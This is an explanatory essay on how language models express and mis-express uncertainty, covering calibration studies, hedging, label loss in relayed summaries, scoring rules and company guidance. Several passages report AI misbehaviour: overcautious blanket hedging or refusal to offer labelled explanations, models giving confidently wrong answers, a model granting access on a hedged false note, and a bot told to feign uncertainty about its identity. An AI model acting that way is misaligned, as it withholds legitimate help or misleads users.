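The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. One set asked the model to guess when a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true figure was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true figure was 92%. Models built to reason before answering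 did much better on this set, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always saying 25%. The worst by far was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It was one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date is no guarantee of good calibration.

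Models' confidence estimates are still far off on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 10% chance. Letting the model choose its own problems probably widened the gap between its estimates and its results, since it would tend to choose problems where it overestimated its chances.

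### Confidence in an explanation

These studies measured confidence in facts, in predictions, or in the model's own ability. None measured confidence that a particular cause explained some ambiguous evidence, and nobody seems to have published a large test of that. In the nearest result, from 2023, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their step-by-step explanations, regardless of quality, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). But those explanations were reasons for an answer, not hypotheses about a cause.

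Models are likely to be worse calibrated on causes, for two reasons. First, questions that the evidence doesn't settle are hard, and models are most overconfident on hard questions. Second, a multiple-choice question lists every possible answer, but a list of causes may omit the true one, as the refrigeration engineer's first list omitted the compressor. A model with an excellent score on ConfidenceBench could make the same mistake. Until somebody tests this, "the timer is probably at fault" deserves less trust than "this timer probably defrosts for 30 minutes by default", even when the same model wrote both.

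### What a model means by "probably"

Most assistants express doubt in words, not percentages. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase.

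The averages carried over fairly well to new questions of the same type, but less well to other types. For GPT-5, the typical error was 11 percentage points on the same type and 26 on a different type. The averages for different phrases were also close together.

Models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of this came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. The manager can therefore learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but not much from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly". Even a consistent hedge may be wrong, because a model can give the same false answer every time.

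### What training changes

A model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal in models' internal activity that tracked whether their answers were right, but their stated confidence followed a second, nearly unrelated signal. Adjusting the internal activity so that stated confidence matched the first signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial models don't have.

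Michael and colleagues point out that if human raters prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach the model to sound confident. Training models to express their uncertainty accurately has had mixed results. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning that made models' hedges match their confidence better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to base its stated confidence on how consistently it answered. The preregistered version failed, and the method worked only after the researchers changed it, so it needs another test.

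### What readers do with a label

Even an accurate label can fail if readers interpret it in different ways, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "a serious possibility". Readers also disagree about which of two texts sounds more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people to make this comparison, and the participants' agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

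Uncertainty labels change how people respond to AI answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let most of them use a fictional AI search engine. Some of these users saw plain answers, some saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and some saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…". The first-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and people who saw them answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

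Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The improvement must have come from general caution, which probably helped because this group had been trusting the system too much. With a more accurate system, the same caution might have led people to reject good answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging has also lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Microsoft now recommends first-person hedges in *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design advice, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

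In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can perceive a model's own uncertainty. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025). In the first experiment, 122 people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the models' usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned internally.

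The measure was the AUC, which Mason and Anand also used and on which guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Those probabilities held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but hardly any of it showed in the text. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

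### Marking the doubtful parts

A label on a whole answer can't show which part is doubtful, so some designers mark individual words or steps. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared these methods in an experiment with 192 people in four groups of 48. Everyone saw the same AI answers to eight medical questions, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

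| What carried an uncertainty mark | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No method improved accuracy, and the small differences in the last column could be chance. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps readers took the unmarked words as verified.

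The result for reasoning steps casts the most doubt on a step-shown rule. People in that group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty score on each. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". A step-shown rule depends on readers using the steps to check the conclusion, but these readers seem to have used them as a substitute for checking. Citations can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they can increase trust even when the cited source gives weak support.

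The steps still have some use, since the manager can't check reasoning that the assistant hides. But an assistant should probably end with a specific action, such as reading the timer's setting, rather than rely on the reader to think of one. The experiment didn't test that. The scores also came from GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain why accuracy didn't improve.

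### When every sentence says "may"

An assistant can avoid being proved wrong by hedging every claim. If it writes "may" in all ten claims about the cold store, the manager has to check all ten to find the three false ones. With assistant B's labels, she could find them by checking five. She will also learn to ignore the word "may", even when it marks a doubt that matters.

Blanket hedging can also make the answers themselves worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a Llama model and a Qwen model with an instruction that a legal department might write, to use words such as "may" or "might" instead of stating facts directly. The instruction did not limit the length or detail of the answers, but both models' answers became about 26% worse on the paper's measure. The paper's explanation is that training had tied the models' knowledge to an assertive style.

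The remedy is to hedge selectively, and Steyvers and colleagues tested a version of it. In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording matched that confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

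Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. Most participants didn't know enough to correct the model, even if they knew its answer was doubtful. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The cold-store manager is in a stronger position, because she can go and read the timer.

### When the label falls off

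A conjecture is often passed on beyond its first reader. The manager may paste it into an email, another assistant may summarise the email, and a third may store the summary. Belem and colleagues tested the first step of this process by asking five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

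When the models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, they changed the certainty in 44–75% of cases. Simple paraphrases of radiology sentences changed it in 24–38%. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One radiologist had mentioned a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 raising the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. People agree only weakly about which text sounds surer, so some of these changes may be too slight for most readers to notice.

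Belem and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts for scientific sentences to preserve the meaning, add no unsupported content, and keep the same level of certainty. Together, these three instructions reduced the changes in newspaper copy from 64% to 42%. Only the third corrected the tendency to sound more certain than the source. A grounding rule that forbids unsupported content may therefore do little to stop a model from changing "may" to "is".

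Longer chains have a slightly different effect. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3 Flash, each with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI. In a short news article, the place name always survived, while hedges typically disappeared after a single step. (The article contained only two hedges, so the exact rate means little.)

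They also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Tentative claims became firmer and the most certain ones milder, until a guess sounded almost the same as a fact. This is as uninformative as blanket hedging, but readers may not notice. People who read relayed texts rated them as more credible than the originals.

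The best-tested remedy is to store the label separately from the sentence. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied AI agents' memory systems, which compress notes to save space. Each of 60 uncertain claims appeared in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim and one with it in a labelled field. For the cold store, the second form might look like this:

> CLAIM: The new timer is running the defrost cycle too long.
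> SOURCE: Inferred from the work order and the temperature log.
> CERTAINTY: Unverified.

Under severe compression, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt for 30% of the notes with fields and 14% of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it for 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Asking the model to restore missing doubts to its notes didn't help either, because the next round of compression removed them again. Fields worked better than brackets, but even with fields, Haiku lost the doubt in most cases, often by dropping the claim altogether.

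An uncertainty label that survives must also affect how the receiving system acts. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested whether models would grant someone access based on a false, hedged note that she was an administrator. GPT-5.4 never did so when the note said "probably" or "might", but a smaller open model did about 81% of the time, whichever hedge the note used. Almost all the models had trouble with hearsay, and one assistant's conjecture becomes hearsay when another assistant reports it.

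## When is a strict rule worth its cost?

A strict grounding rule excludes some true explanations to avoid some false ones. Philosophers were already debating this kind of trade-off in the nineteenth century, and a scoring rule from 2025 provides a way to estimate when it is worthwhile.

### Clifford's ship and James's reply

The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford opens his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief" with a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner "knew that she was old, and not overwell built at the first" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). He talks himself out of his doubts, the ship sinks, and the emigrants drown. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it was sound.

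A teaching text from Queensborough Community College quotes Clifford's general rule that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He held this partly because people inherit a common stock of beliefs and pass it on, so one person's carelessness spoils something that others rely on, as a false diagnosis can spoil a medical record.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that gaining truth and avoiding error are different aims. Someone who cares only about avoiding error can succeed completely by believing nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. Similarly, a program can score 100% for faithfulness by answering "Not mentioned" to every question.

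James defended believing something without enough evidence only where a person has to choose, the choice matters, and the evidence can't settle it. He thought scientists could usually wait for more evidence.

Both men were writing about belief, and an assistant can offer a labelled conjecture without asking anyone to believe it. Clifford forbids the shipowner to believe that the ship is sound, but that doesn't stop anyone from suspecting a problem. His story is rather awkward for a strict grounding rule. Suppose the ship's papers listed her repairs and her many safe voyages. An assistant under an entailment rule could have summarised the voyages, but it couldn't have added that she might now be unfit for sea, and the passengers needed somebody to act on that suspicion.

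*Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on the essay, adds that how much evidence is enough depends on the purpose. Evidence too weak to justify scrapping the ship may be enough to justify inspecting it.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because tests reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are graded this way.

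They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A penalty of 4 points corresponds to a threshold of 80%, and a penalty of 9 to a threshold of 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

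The point for a right answer represents James's first aim, and the penalty represents his second. An ordinary exam has a threshold of zero. As the threshold approaches 100%, the penalty grows without limit and the model should answer only when certain, which is close to what Clifford wanted.

Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it does, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A developer building one assistant for one purpose has an easier job. For example, the manager of a cold store can estimate what it costs to replace a working timer by mistake.

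A confidence threshold differs from a grounding rule. Under an 80% threshold, a model that is 99% sure of a footballer's team from memory should answer even if no document names the team. The threshold scheme also leaves out hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues call their own division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", and note that a model can also hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question.

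### Labelled conjecture as a third option

The calculation changes when the assistant may also offer a labelled conjecture. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the choice, and nobody has measured them.

| Response | If right | If wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | +1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
| Labelled conjecture | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8p − 0.2 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct conjecture is less useful to the manager than a correct assertion because she still has to check it, but a wrong conjecture wastes only the time she spends checking.

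If p is the probability that an explanation is correct, offering it as a conjecture is better than staying silent when 0.8p > 0.2, or when p is above 25%. Asserting it is better than conjecturing when 5p − 4 > 0.8p − 0.2, or when p is above about 90%. Conjecture is the best choice between those two figures. If the assistant could only assert or stay silent, it should say nothing about any explanation with a probability below 80%.

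The refrigeration engineer's three estimates for the timer show how this works.

| What she knew | Probability | Assertion | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her colleague mentioned the compressor | 67% | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| After her colleague mentioned it | 29% | −2.55 | +0.03 |
| After she also measured a 90-minute defrost | 95% | +0.75 | +0.56 |

At 29%, the timer is barely worth mentioning. If the check took a day, the loss from a wrong conjecture would exceed 0.2, which is too high to justify mentioning it.

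Labeling a claim as a conjecture also limits the damage from overconfidence. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled only about 10% of the geometry problems it had predicted it could settle. At that probability, a conjecture loses an average of 0.12 points, compared with 3.5 for an assertion. Abstaining would have scored better still, but the model's predictions were too optimistic to indicate that.

### What happens if readers ignore the label

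Suppose the manager reads "the timer may be at fault" as "the timer was at fault" and orders a new one. A wrong conjecture then loses 4 points, the same as a wrong assertion, while a right one still earns 0.6. Its expected score becomes 4.6p − 4, which is lower than the score for assertion at every probability above zero, so there is no longer a range in which conjecture is best. The assistant should say nothing up to 80% and assert above that.

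Most groups of readers will include some who heed the label and some who ignore it. If a quarter ignore it, a wrong conjecture loses an average of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 1.15 points. Conjecture is then best only between about 66% and 88%, which excludes the timer at 29%. If more than about 58% of readers ignore the label, conjecture is never the best choice. A fairly small minority of careless readers is therefore enough to make weak conjectures a bad idea, but it takes a majority to rule out strong ones.

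Experiments on whether readers heed labels have had mixed results, so a developer would have to estimate this share for the product's own users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, suggests a useful exercise for such decisions, in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and chooses the response that works best as a policy for all of them. At 29%, "check the timer" is a good policy if the 1,000 people are refrigeration engineers, but not if most of them will paste the answer into an insurance claim.

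### Which tasks need strictness

Suppose a conjecture does G good when it is right and L harm when it is wrong. Offering it is better than staying silent if its probability of being right is above L/(G + L). The figures in this table are also invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Task | G | L | Conjecture beats silence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a cause for a freezer fault | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
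| Suggest a deadly disease that a cheap test can detect | 3 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Fill a gap in a summary of a patient's record | 0.1 | 2 | 95% |
| Supply the missing words of a quotation | 0 | 1 | never |

Quotation is the clearest case for a strict rule, because even when a guessed quotation is right, it has almost no value to a reader who still doesn't know what the person said. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has a similar example about an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text and that is useless if one character is wrong. Under the spec, a model that can't produce the correct hash of "gremlin" should recommend a tool that computes it, and answering "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash is a violation.

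Similarly, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* couldn't have fixed their filing by marking each invented case citation as uncertain. A guess about where to search may help a lawyer who is still doing research, but it doesn't belong in the finished document.

Legal argument, however, needs a less strict rule than legal citation. Suppose a court ruled in 1890 that the owner of a runaway cart must pay for the damage, and a lawyer wants to apply this to a delivery robot. No ruling mentions robots. An assistant that may only restate the rulings can't help with the argument, which is most of what the client is paying for. The assistant should be strict about the name, date and wording of the 1890 case, then offer the extension to robots as an argument, with reasons for and against it.

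A summary of a patient's record should include only what the record supports, because the next doctor may rely on it without checking. The assistant loses little by keeping its own hypotheses for a separate differential diagnosis.

In diagnosis, geological interpretation and the search for hypotheses, readers know that the sources usually don't contain the answer, and they can often test a suggestion. These tasks favour the rule that requires traceable premises and a visible step to a labelled conclusion. The payoffs in the second row of the table are why a doctor mentions Rocky Mountain spotted fever even when two other explanations are more likely. With those payoffs, an assistant should mention the disease well before it becomes probable.

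These fields have exceptions. In an emergency, the doctor may have no time to examine the grounds. A conjecture about a person can also do harm, even when carefully labeled. If an assistant says "the technician may have set the timer wrongly", the technician could lose future work. The manager would make the same check if told "the timer may be set too long".

How strict the rule needs to be therefore depends more on the type of statement than on the profession. The doctor in Missouri needs the same assistant to give her an exact platelet count and a speculative list of causes within the same minute.

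### The case for one strict rule everywhere

A developer may reasonably object that this is too complicated, because the assistant would have to recognise the task, judge the reader and estimate a probability, and it could get any of these wrong. A rule to state only what the documents support avoids these judgements.

Askell and colleagues give a good account of why somebody might prefer such a rule, although they generally favour judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense under any of these conditions:

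- Errors are so costly that people need to be able to predict and evaluate the model's behaviour.
- There is reason to think that individual judgement isn't robust enough.
- The lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

All three can apply to grounding. Invented evidence can ruin a legal case or a patient's treatment. Two of OpenAI's leading models guess more often than they decline when they don't know a fact, which casts doubt on their judgement about when to speculate. And people can abuse permission to speculate. A restaurant owner could ask an assistant whether a rival might have poisoned its customers, then publish the answer as fact. A vitamin seller could instruct an assistant to tell customers that the pills "may" help with cancer.

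A model could also learn to abuse the permission during training. If a developer rewarded it with the payoffs above, it would gain by adding every hypothesis it considered more than 25% likely. If only one cause can be right, at most three can each be more than 25% likely, so a well-calibrated model would offer at most three. An overconfident one might offer seven, and its manager would lose time checking them.

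The most convincing argument for a strict rule is that it makes answers easier to audit. An auditor needs only the answer and the documents to check whether the rule was followed. Judging whether the evidence gave good reason to suspect the timer also requires knowledge of refrigeration, and a company that handles a million answers a day can't have an engineer read each one.

But a strict rule is harder to audit than it looks. Under the same definition of "unsupported", GPT-5.4 flagged more than four times as many correct answers as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Such an audit also counts only false or unsupported statements, not omissions such as a patient's disease that nobody mentioned, so it will tend to make the rule look better than it is.

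The rule also doesn't stop a determined abuser. "The restaurant changed its fish supplier on Monday, and eleven customers were ill on Tuesday" may be entirely true and supported by two documents, but it insinuates the same cause as the speculation and leaves out the "might".

Askell and colleagues also worry about rigid rules because they think training a model on a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. In their example, Claude is trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, and might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. A model trained to delete every unsupported explanation might learn something similar. Askell and colleagues present their claim about broad effects as their current understanding, not as a measured result,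 so it is little more than a reason for caution.

A uniform strict rule seems worthwhile for an assistant with a narrow job, such as telling customers what their insurance policy says. It may also be the best available choice when a developer can't tell what readers will do with the answers and can't check conjectures. But the rule suppresses too much legitimate inference in a general assistant that people ask to explain why something happened.

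### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Neither company tells its models to follow a strict grounding rule by default. Askell and colleagues write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and that failing to help usually has a downside, even if it is sometimes worth accepting. They describe a weak duty to share information and a stronger duty not to deceive. These duties give some weight to conveying truth but more to avoiding error, as Clifford might have wished.

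*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the honesty properties that Anthropic wants. Askell and colleagues also count "epistemic cowardice" as a breach of honesty, meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people. An assistant that answers "it could be many things" when the evidence clearly favours the timer may be obeying a rule rather than being cowardly, but the manager still gets the same unhelpful answer.

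The *Model Spec* is more specific. The version of October 2025 ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The illustrative payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0, −0.2 and −4 follow the same order, but a model can't decide when to speak from the order alone. If a hedged right answer earned 0.1 and a hedged wrong one lost 1, the ranking would be unchanged, but a conjecture would beat silence only if it had more than a 91% chance of being right. At those odds a plain assertion would score higher, so conjecture would never be the best choice. OpenAI deals with this partly through a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and should take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm.

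In one of OpenAI's examples, which closely resembles the cold-store question, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. The approved answer gives the reported reasons, adds a reason why the buyer "might also be interested", and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states a motive as fact and one that declines to suggest any motive because "it's all just speculation at this point". An entailment rule would forbid the "might also" sentence in the approved answer.

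OpenAI also wants its models to express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This makes conversation more natural, but it leaves out the number a reader needs to apply any threshold. A developer whose users must choose between several causes should probably ask for percentages.

The two companies treat invention similarly when everyone knows it is invention. OpenAI lets a model make up government statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know aren't direct expressions of the speaker's own views, and they count brainstorming as performative. A brainstormed list still shouldn't include a made-up display reading, because the manager expects only the causes to be guesses.

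OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over what a developer may change. OpenAI classes its advice on uncertainty as a guideline, the easiest kind of instruction to override, so a developer can replace it with a strict grounding rule. A developer can also explicitly override the default against lying. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot not to reveal that it is based on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets developers restrict Claude to certain tasks and have it decline certain questions, so they can set a strict rule too. But Askell and colleagues say developers may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

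OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and removes outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. The clarification about premises matters for explanation because someone who asks "Why did the new timer fail?" assumes that it failed.

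Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. In March 2026, OpenAI reported overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. Those scores cover the whole document, so they don't measure how often a model answers questions about causes well.

### Separating findings from interpretation

A developer doesn't have to choose one rule for the whole answer. Radiologists commonly divide a report into "findings", which describe what the image shows, and an "impression", which gives their view of what it means. An assistant can do the same, with a strict rule for the first part and a looser one for the second. For the cold store, the answer might look like this:

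> **Findings**
> F1. The room warmed from −20 °C to −9 °C between 02:10 and 03:40 on Sunday. (Temperature log)
> F2. The door was shut all night. (Door log)
> F3. A technician replaced the defrost timer at 16:00 on Saturday. (Work order)
> F4. The timer stops the cooling and heats the coils, for a period that the installer sets. (Manual)
>
> **Interpretation**
> H1. An overlong defrost period may have caused the warming, based on F1, F3 and F4. Reading the timer's setting would test this.
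> H2. The compressor may have caused the warming by overheating, cutting out and restarting, based on F1 and general knowledge of compressors. Looking for a record of cut-outs would test this.
> Other causes remain possible.

This layout keeps much of what makes a strict rule easy to audit. A program can check each finding against its document, as it would under an entailment rule. In the second part, it can check that every hypothesis refers to a numbered finding, includes a test and adds no new observation. A made-up display reading would fail in either part, because no document contains it. The program would not check whether the documents entail H1, because nobody claims they do. It also couldn't tell whether H1 is a good hypothesis, so someone who knows refrigeration would still need to review a sample.

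The division isn't always clean, because "the door was shut all night" already includes the assumption that the door sensor worked. Radiologists similarly have to interpret a shadow before they can describe it. The findings should therefore stay close to the record. A safer wording of F2 would be "the door log shows no opening."

Tests of related designs give some support to parts of this one. Kwon's results on compressed notes support giving each doubt its own field. Geologists did better when they had to write down a structure's history, so a required "based on" line might improve the hypotheses as well as make them visible. But a tidy page of numbered findings could discourage readers from checking the sources, as diagrams of an AI's reasoning steps did.

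None of those experiments directly tested a two-part answer. A developer could compare it with a strict answer and an ordinary one on the same closed cases, and count how often readers found the true cause, how often they acted on a false one, and how many ran the suggested test before acting. It would be worth including readers who receive only the second half, because someone will eventually copy H1 into an email without the findings. The words "possible cause" should therefore appear in H1 itself as well as in the heading above it.
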